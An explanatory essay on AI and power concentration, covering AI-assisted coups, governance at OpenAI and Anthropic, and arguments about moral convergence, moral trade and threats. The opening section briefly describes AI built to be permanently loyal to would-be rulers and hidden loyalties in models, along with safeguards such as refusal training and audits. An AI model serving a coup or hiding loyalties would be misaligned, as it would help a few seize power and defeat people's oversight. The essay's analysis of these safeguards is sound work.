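A coup of this kind could also stop rulers from being replaced. Human supporters may change sides or grow old, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that it would be much easier to make AI supporters permanently loyal. A regime or its values could then last far longer than any ruler has, which would be a case of lock-in.

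The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design and, for some routes to a coup, that armies and governments come to depend on it. Davidson and colleagues think precautions could make the risk of a coup very low. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with one, have outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and build security that even senior executives can't get around. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person directs enough of it to seize power.

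They also want companies to share their most capable systems with several independent parties. This conflicts with the case for restricting dangerous models, since each additional party might misuse or leak them. Giving a few courts, legislators and outside auditors supervised access would be a compromise.

### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

OpenAI's founders tried to bind the organisation to its aims by making it a nonprofit. From 2019, the nonprofit's board controlled a for-profit subsidiary and capped its investors' returns. The directors had a duty to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive.

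On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. A law firm later concluded that trust had broken down but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

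The staff and Microsoft overruled the board, although no one had the formal power to, because the board would otherwise have been left in charge of a company with hardly anyone in it. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale. The directors had weakened their position by giving almost no details about their decision, so people who might have supported them had nothing to judge it by. TIME reported that Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

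In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose, and dropped the limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions, one of which lets a safety committee halt the release of a model. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

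Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Michigan Public (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

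The dispute over timing shows how hard it is to enforce a founding purpose that an organisation abandons gradually. OpenAI argued that the three-year limit for suing had run out because Musk stopped donating directly in 2017 and the company set up its profit-making arm in 2019, according to the Daily Journal. Musk replied that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's investment in 2023. On OpenAI's account, a donor would have had to sue by 2022, probably before ChatGPT had made the company famous. Musk also owned a rival AI company, which made it easier to doubt his motives.

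### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic assigned a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to guard its mission. The trust holds a special class of shares that at first let it elect one of five directors, and later a majority, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. The trustees choose their own successors. According to Anthropic, they own no part of the company and take no share of its profits, so a rising share price gives them no personal reason to overlook a danger.

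A group that controls most of a board's seats can still lack a majority of its votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company's board shortly before it went public. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, ordinary shareholders two and other investors one, but one of the trust's seats was vacant. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken the tie.

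In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Under the October filing, a company the founders own together holds the share that carries their 50.1% of the vote. Lichtenberg reported that the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares and can do so without losing any of this control. Their control ends only when the joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

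The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to burn through billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market, so investors will need patience. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from Harvard Law School that investors could block the mission, but that was before the founders' share existed. Outside shareholders now can't win an ordinary vote against the founders. The giving pledge also weakens the founders' financial motives, though Fortune called it "voluntary, revocable". But the arrangement doesn't limit the founders' own power, which would matter if their judgement changed.

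| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The Foundation | The trust chooses most of them |
| Who chooses the guardians | The Foundation's own directors | The trustees |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The company's board |
| Who decides most other shareholder votes | A majority of shares | The founders |
| Who can change the arrangement | The boards, under the eye of two attorneys general | The trust, or possibly a large majority of shareholders |

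The last entry for Anthropic is the least certain. loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders overrule the trust, but the trust agreement is secret. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without asking the trustees. If that still holds, the threshold is 75%, and the founders' share counts, the founders could block any change, and could force one through with about half of the other votes. Outsiders would need to see the agreement to know whether the trust can restrain the founders.

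A formal right to dismiss Amodei would not settle a crisis either. Anthropic's staff might follow him, as OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman. The trust would be in a stronger position if it could publish its reasons and regulators were ready to support it.

### Who should have the power

Karpf, who objects to letting the industry regulate itself, thinks commercial ambition distorts even sincere intentions in predictable ways. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

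Karpf applies this to the embedded evaluators as well. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He would rather see government agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law and hold AI companies liable for harm.

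His argument against self-regulation is convincing, and Amodei's later proposals, made in November, partly meet it by asking for compulsory evaluators and government tests. But selection, change and replacement affect officials too. In 2026, the government that would enforce the rules had just punished Anthropic after the company sought limits on mass surveillance. A public agency is a better judge than the company only if courts, legislators and voters can restrain the agency too.

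Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, argues for giving more power to responsible people because better leaders would improve many decisions at once. It calls for leaders who are cooperative, thoughtful, humble and competent, and who act for the whole of society. AI researchers can help by choosing whom to work for, investors by choosing whom to fund, journalists by exposing bad leaders, and voters by rejecting them.

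MacAskill also argues that one decision-maker can be better than many. Suppose the future depends on five challenges, and failing at any one makes it worthless. If a different person handles each challenge, with an 80% chance of success, all five go well only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A single leader who has a 70% chance of getting everything right, and otherwise gets everything wrong, succeeds more than twice as often despite being worse at each challenge.

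The result depends on how bad failure is. If each failure removes only a fifth of the remaining value, the many decision-makers achieve about 82% of the possible value and the single leader about 80%. If a bad leader's future would be worse than nothing, relying on a single leader is even riskier. In the original example, the single leader's advantage disappears once that future is about 1.24 times as bad as the best one is good. Malevolent and fanatical leaders matter most here, because a merely incompetent ruler would be unlikely to produce a future that bad.

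MacAskill warns that people who gain power may not use it as nobly as they expect, and may be wrong about who is responsible, including about themselves. He does not conclude that one person should rule. Other things being equal, he prefers systems that distribute power and let people argue with and learn from one another.

Others think most of the people now in charge would be decent enough. Past rulers had to fear rivals, poverty and early death, and they could lose their position by being generous. Someone who controlled obedient, superhuman AI would face none of this. He could improve everyone's life while giving up almost nothing, so even slight goodwill would be enough for him to do it.

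This is a reasonable guess about an average company leader, but the person who ends up with total control may not be average. Suppose 4% of powerful people are malevolent, and that they are five times as likely as the others to seize control if they get the chance. They would then make up about 17% of those who seized it, or about half if they were 25 times as likely. A fanatic could also have plenty of goodwill towards his own side and none for anyone else. The optimistic view is therefore more plausible if someone gains power by accident than if they have to take it.

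### Character compared with checks

Checks can improve behaviour without putting better people in charge, as they did in two countries where outsiders could punish misconduct. Olken (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads, and told a randomly chosen group of them that government auditors were certain to inspect their project, when the usual chance was 4%. Missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points. In Brazil, Ferraz and Finan (2011) found that mayors who could stand for re-election misused 27% less public money than those who could not.

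The advantage of checks grows with each change of leader. Suppose each leader has a 90% chance of staying well-meaning, and an independent check stops 80% of those who do not.

| Leaders in a row | No serious abuse, character alone | No serious abuse, with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 3 | 73% | 94% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |

Choosing better leaders also helps. If each leader had a 95% chance of staying well-meaning, ten leaders in a row would avoid serious abuse 60% of the time without the check and 90% of the time with it. These figures assume that no leader can disable the check, but a malevolent leader would try to do that first.

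Checks such as boards and regulators can wrongly stop a good leader. They also depend on the character of the people who run them. A director has to be willing to dismiss a popular chief executive, and an evaluator has to report bad news about a possible future employer. And no rule covers every case, so a leader who discovers an unexpected danger during a training run may have to act before anyone else can.

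These checks depend on people whom AI may soon allow a leader to do without, so setting them up is urgent. Davidson and colleagues want them in place before AI can substantially help with a coup. Powerful people would have to accept limits on themselves, but each has a selfish reason to do so while it is still unclear which of them would win.

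## Whether people with power would aim for a good future

Checks on power can stop leaders from abusing it, but leaders who behave well may still settle for a future far worse than the best they could have achieved. Paul Christiano, later a leading AI safety researcher, gave two reasons for hope in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). The first is that people who want good lives for themselves may bargain their way to a world that is good to live in. The second is that altruists, who want the whole world to go well, may create most of its value.

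Someone who holds the first of these two views would try to keep governments effective and markets efficient, and help people find out what really makes them happy, while someone who holds the second would try to spread altruistic values and give altruists more influence.

Christiano thinks altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. Self-interested people have little reason to bring large numbers of happy people into existence, which he considers a huge source of value, or to make sure that later generations can enjoy life. They might leave behind a universe full of machines that feel nothing, or minds that crave survival but feel no joy.

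Altruists with 1% of the resources would create most of the value only if they got more than 99 times as much value from each unit as everyone else does. If they got ten times as much, they would create about 9% of the total. A ratio above 99 is plausible on Christiano's own ethics, in which a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. It is less plausible for someone who cares mainly about how well people live rather than how many people there are, because self-interested people are fairly good at improving their own lives.

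### Selection for patience

Christiano also expects altruists to gain influence over time. He argues that competition mostly rewards patience, though many people fear it will weed out kindness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Patient investors end up richer than impatient ones. People who care about the future may have more children, or use their political influence to shape the next century's government instead of winning today's disputes.

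Christiano offers two explanations for why history doesn't look like this. Animals, including humans, rarely plan far ahead, and they can't reliably pass on their values. Parents raise children who disagree with them, and a charitable foundation can grow only by hiring staff, whose values slowly replace the founder's. AI could remove both obstacles if people learned to build successors that plan well and keep the values they start with. A commenter doubts that people could build such systems soon enough, or that the systems would survive competition from cruder designs. Christiano puts the chance of success above 50% but below 90%.

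The argument also depends on people wanting good things for the distant future, since patient people aren't necessarily kind. Christiano thinks they mostly do, because people tend to think about the far future in moral terms, care about fairness, and dislike permanently locking in values chosen hastily. He guesses that a future shaped by everyone's long-term wishes would be perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped by his own, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

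### Fanatics and hesitant altruists

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests this reasoning with a model of how groups with different values grow. If x is a group's share of the population, f its growth rate and f̄ the average growth rate, the share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

A group's share of the population therefore rises whenever the group grows faster than average. Suppose altruists who care about the long run start at 1% of the population and grow at a rate of 1.5 a year, while everyone else cares only about the near future and grows at a rate of 1. The altruists make up about 10% of the population after 5 years and 60% after 10. If their growth rate is higher by only 0.1 instead of 0.5, they need about 46 years to reach half the population.

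Crawford then adds a group of fanatics, who also care about the long run but want something terrible. They start at 0.2% of the population and grow at a rate of 1.8. The altruists now peak at about 20% and then decline. By the time they peak, the fanatics already make up half the population.

Crawford thinks it equally implausible that fanatics would always grow faster than altruists and that altruists would always outgrow every fanatical movement. Fanatical movements often spread in bursts when people are afraid and want a strong group to belong to, as Nazism did in the 1930s. In another version of the model, ten fanatical groups take turns growing very fast and do badly the rest of the time. Altruists who start at 5% and grow steadily make up more than 90% of the population once every group has had its turn, even though at every point some fanatical group was growing faster.

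A group's influence also depends on more than its size. Fanatics are more willing to seize power, while altruists who know how little they understand may hesitate to do anything irreversible, such as building their values permanently into AI. People with no interest in the distant future can still shape it, and Crawford gives the example of Trump withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement. Altruists who gained control might train an AI that didn't share their values, or one whose values they later regretted. Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to put a precise probability on a good future.

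The growth rates are invented, so the model can't predict who will win. But it shows a gap in Christiano's argument. Patience helps any group that cares about the long run, including one that wants to persecute its enemies, so how good the outcome is depends on what the patient people want.

### Why moral agreement may not last

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) argues that only a narrow range of likely futures achieves most of the possible value. Society could still reach a future in that range if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, asks whether people would similarly aim for the best future.

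The simplest route would be moral convergence, in which people with different starting views arrive at the same moral view and act on it. That view would also have to be right, and people would have to want whatever is best, even if it differed from what they now favour. But many people who help the poor, for example, would keep doing so even if they learned that something else did more good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is unlikely even under good conditions, though some readers of their early drafts thought it so likely that even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a near-best future.

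People agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want will both support curing a disease. If they could design minds, however, the first might choose minds that feel constant bliss and have hardly any desires, which the second would consider close to worthless. Some agreement also comes from social pressure and may not last without it. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

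People also haven't reflected on morality for very long, and views that are close now could end up far apart, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse model moral reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time. On this model, 100 times as much reflection would leave them 10 times as far apart. This may be too pessimistic, since good arguments could lead different people towards the same views.

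Moral progress so far gives some reason for hope. Many societies have abolished slavery, extended rights to women and adopted democracy. But people who hold modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. Modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, or more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. The trend also may not be worldwide. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which they have not vetted. It found that over 40 years Western countries became more accepting of things like divorce and homosexuality, while acceptance in Africa and Asia stayed level or fell.

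Much past progress also came from people who campaigned for their own rights. Chickens can't do this, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Companies could design digital minds that never complain, however badly people treat them.

AI advisers could settle factual disputes and point out errors in people's reasoning, which would remove some moral disagreements. People would still choose which advice to take, much as politicians appoint advisers who share their outlook. They might also choose not to act on the views they expect they would reach after more reflection. For example, someone might buy a birthday present for a partner even though they suspect that, after endless moral reflection, they would spend the money on strangers.

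The character of AI advisers also matters, and MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that only a few people at each of a handful of AI companies are deciding it. He doubts that companies will build AI that is uncertain about morality and tries to find out what is good. They want predictable judgements and no controversy, and an AI that acted on its own view of the good could be harder for people to control.

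### With moral facts and without them

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, people who reason well could converge on those truths. But the truth could be strange and demanding. On one view of moral judgement, believing that an act is wrong always gives a person some motivation not to do it. If so, people might avoid learning the truth, as some avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. On the opposing view, a person can sincerely believe that something is wrong and not care, so everyone might learn the truth and ignore it.

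Anti-realists think there are no objective facts about what is good. One version, subjectivism, identifies what is good with what a person wants, or would want after careful reflection. Motivating people to pursue what is good is then much less of a problem, but agreement becomes harder, because people start with different wishes and may reflect in different ways. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Shared human nature offers little guidance about experiences that no human has had. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

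They therefore doubt the common belief that humans would agree with one another after reflection but not with AIs or aliens. If something about the world leads humans to the right view, it should lead AIs and aliens there too, and if nothing does, humans will probably end up disagreeing with one another. Some commenters replied that after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want. The essay compares this confidence to that of a six-year-old who is sure of staying best friends with a classmate forever.

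The argument depends on the claim that only a narrow range of futures would be good. Someone who would be happy with any future in which people live freely and nothing horrible happens doesn't need everyone else to agree on the ideal experience.

### Does wealth make people generous?

People might become more altruistic without changing their values, simply because they run out of things to buy for themselves. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

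log(c) + 0.001x

where c is what they spend on themselves, x is what they give away and log is the natural logarithm. An extra unit of personal spending adds 1/c, which shrinks as c grows, while an extra unit of giving always adds 0.001. The two are equal when c is 1,000. The person therefore keeps the first 1,000 units and gives away everything above that.

| Wealth | Amount kept | Share given away |
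|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Even someone with this weak a concern for others would give them nearly all of a vast fortune. If AI made decision-makers millions of times richer, they might therefore use most of their resources altruistically.

Today's billionaires don't behave like this. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate their total wealth at $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Charity is a larger share of what they spend, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at perhaps 20–50%, because billionaires reinvest much of what they earn. Some may also give away more later. The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away most of their shares fits the formula better.

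Some selfish desires may also never be satisfied. Some people might want 1,000 more years of bliss as much as the first 1,000, or want to collect galaxies as a hobby, or want bigger monuments than their rivals have. Suppose the person in the example also gets a benefit of 0.002 from each unit spent on collecting galaxies. They would then keep 500 units for ordinary spending, put the other 999,500 into the collection and give nothing away. Very rich people would spend most of their wealth on whichever desire is hardest to satisfy, and that desire may come from vanity or a misguided ideology.

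Altruists might still come to own a larger share of the world's wealth by saving more, as Christiano expects. But if they start with 1% of it and their wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they need about 230 years to own half. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people may make the most important decisions, and make them permanent, long before that.

In Christiano's first picture, altruism matters much less. People seeking wealth for themselves have made humanity far richer than anyone intended, and people seeking good lives might create a near-best world in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this could work if self-interested people learned which experiences are best by having them. But the best experiences may be possible only for minds very unlike ours, which a selfish person has no reason to create. A selfish person may even have a reason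 to create digital servants with bad lives.

### Moral trade

Perhaps only a minority will ever hold the right moral view and care enough to act on it, but moral trade could still let them shape much of the future. In a moral trade, parties with different moral views make an exchange that gives each more of what they value. For example, if Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie stopping littering, and both will think the world has improved.

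Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to space. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other galaxies within reach. To use invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 galaxies and each group starts with half of every one. Without a trade, the utilitarians achieve 50% of what they want, and the majority has to share the Milky Way. After the trade, the majority has the whole Milky Way, which is all it needs, and the utilitarians have 99.9% of the resources.

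Groups could also trade because some want resources sooner or accept more risk than others. Sometimes one project can satisfy two views. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value wisdom might create a society that has both. AI could help people find and enforce such bargains, as it could with treaties between rivals.

For Moorhouse and MacAskill, the minority could be as small as one in a million people, which today would be about 8,000. They consider this combination of partial agreement and trade the most likely route to a mostly-great future.

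### Where trade fails

Trade achieves little when every group wants as much as possible of the same thing. Two groups that worship different gods each want the temples for themselves, even though they may seem to have a lot in common. Either could strike a better bargain with an environmentalist, who wants something different. The Milky Way bargain works because the majority is content with one galaxy. If its members became so rich that they wanted the other galaxies too, the utilitarians would have to compete with them.

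Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, about one in 100 of the people who always want more would be. If resources were divided in proportion to those numbers and trade added nothing, altruists would control about 1% of what the groups were competing for. Even that estimate assumes the altruists agree with one another.

Concentrated power makes trade less useful because fewer views are represented. If one person in 1,000 holds the right view, a ruling group of ten chosen at random has only a 1% chance of including anyone who does. Expansion into space could concentrate power further. MacAskill thinks the first country or company to reach distant resources is reasonably likely to keep them, so later bargaining would start from a very unequal division.

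Sharing power widely brings a different danger, because a majority can ban something that matters enormously to a minority. Most rich countries prohibit MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people don't value but some value highly. A future majority might ban the best experiences that technology makes possible, whatever the minority offered in return. A fair voting rule would not prevent this, since a ban can reflect what most people want.

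Agreements may be easier to reach early. People whose wishes are still modest might settle for a small part of space, and because nobody yet knows which moral view they would hold after long reflection, everyone has a reason to choose fair rules.

Threats could do the most damage. A group might commit to doing something that others consider terrible unless they hand over resources. If the others give in, the group gains power through its willingness to do harm, and if they refuse, it may carry out the threat. Suppose 1% of all resources went into carrying out threats. If harm and benefit count equally, the future would lose at most two percentage points of its value, one from the lost resources and one from the harm. If harm counts 100 times as much as benefit, the other 99% of resources could not make up for the harm.

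How well trade works therefore depends on which moral view is right. On some views, more resources add no value beyond a certain point. This table summarises Moorhouse and MacAskill's judgements about whether trade would produce a mostly-great future.

| The right moral view | Some groups carry out threats | Nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, and benefits can offset harm | Likely | Likely |
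| Value has a ceiling, and harm counts far more or separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has no ceiling, and benefits can offset harm | Unlikely, unless rival views can share resources | Unlikely, unless rival views can share resources |
| Value has no ceiling, and harm counts far more | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless rival views can share resources |

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice. They admit that they have not studied the problem in depth. Little public research exists, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely. Existing laws forbid blackmail and extortion but still allow some harmful threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every group would accept a law against all of them.

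### How good the future might be

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of early versions of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to 5–10% after further analysis. In a summary of the essay, he says the estimate leaves aside futures containing suffering on a vast scale, which he calls "a big caveat".

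The estimate is an average, so it doesn't mean that the future will probably be 5–10% as good as it could be. A 5% chance of a near-perfect future, with almost no value otherwise, gives about the same figure as a future certain to reach 5%. The estimate is also one person's judgement, and a few arguments changed it about tenfold.

If 5% is right, the case for improving the future is stronger, because perfecting the future would add 76 times as much value as removing all risk of catastrophe. The earlier calculation, which assumed 10%, gave a figure of 36 times.

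### Seeking power in order to do good

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people could do little to improve the future by trying to take control of it, even if others won't come to share the right values. Suppose views never converge, and someone holds one billionth of the world's power. Through trade and the chance of influencing a major decision, the future would have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if that person controlled everything. A lifetime of successful power-seeking might multiply both the person's power and the future's value by 100, a gain of about one millionth of the value under full control.

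Now suppose that views would converge under good conditions, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that a surviving future would achieve 10% of the possible value. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000 would add 0.00001 × 0.1, which is also one part in a million of the possible value. Improving a surviving future by that amount would add nearly as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a person who devoted a lifetime to either goal could do more than that, without seeking power.

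The comparison also depends on how likely convergence is. If the chance is only 10%, a lifetime's work would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about one in 11,000 to match the power-seeker's gain. That is harder, but may be possible for someone in the right job. Another of MacAskill's reasons, described in the essay as much more debatable, is that he expects to care less about what happens on a cosmic scale if views don't converge.

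In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the argument doesn't work for people who are already extremely powerful. If the head of a leading AI company held a thousandth of the world's power, a hundredfold increase would bring it to a tenth, and by the same arithmetic no ordinary good work could match that gain. The people most able to seize control would therefore need other reasons for restraint, such as the chance that their own values are wrong or the fact that their rivals can reason the same way.

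### Aiming for the best or improving what we have

In April 2026, Tremlett invited EA Forum members to question Moorhouse about the essays (*Better Futures Highlight Week*). *Convergence and Compromise* compares reaching a mostly-great future to sailing to a small, distant island. One member objected to this comparison in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, preferring to think of society as the ship, moving through better and worse waters. Since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect to miss the island, the member suggested, it might make more sense to improve the ship.

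Moorhouse replied that asking whether an action makes a great future more likely is only a rule of thumb. He was wary of using it to justify a desperate gamble, such as giving someone total power and hoping they choose well. He hoped that aiming for the best and making steady improvements would mostly lead to the same choices, since concentrated power looks bad by both standards. The contributor responded with the philosopher Gerald Gaus's point that the nearest improvement sometimes moves society further from the ideal. For instance, permanently dividing space among today's governments might prevent a war but rule out a much better arrangement later.

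Another contributor objected that the essays assume the future will be good on balance. Moorhouse said they left out futures worse than nothing to keep the argument focused, and that he didn't consider such futures very unlikely. A 5% chance of a future as bad as the best one is good would roughly cancel out the lower end of MacAskill's estimated range. Moorhouse also warned that a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value could still be far better than the present.

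The thread also discussed whether AI will be good at moral reasoning. Developers can train a model well when they have plenty of data or quick feedback. Philosophy offers little of either, because people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. One contributor feared that AI would become better at making bad ideas sound convincing than at finding true ones, and wanted to pause development now to work on the problem. Another thought a pause in two years might be ten times as useful, because AI could then help. The second contributor added that AI might speed up philosophy more than experimental sciences, because philosophy needs only thought.

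The first contributor answered that an early pause could make a later one easier, by setting a precedent and leading to AI that reasons better about values. The second worried that a pause that achieved nothing would make a later one harder. The first also suggested using the pause to study how AI could become competent at philosophy and to persuade AI companies to take the question seriously. Few people were yet doing such work, the first contributor noted.
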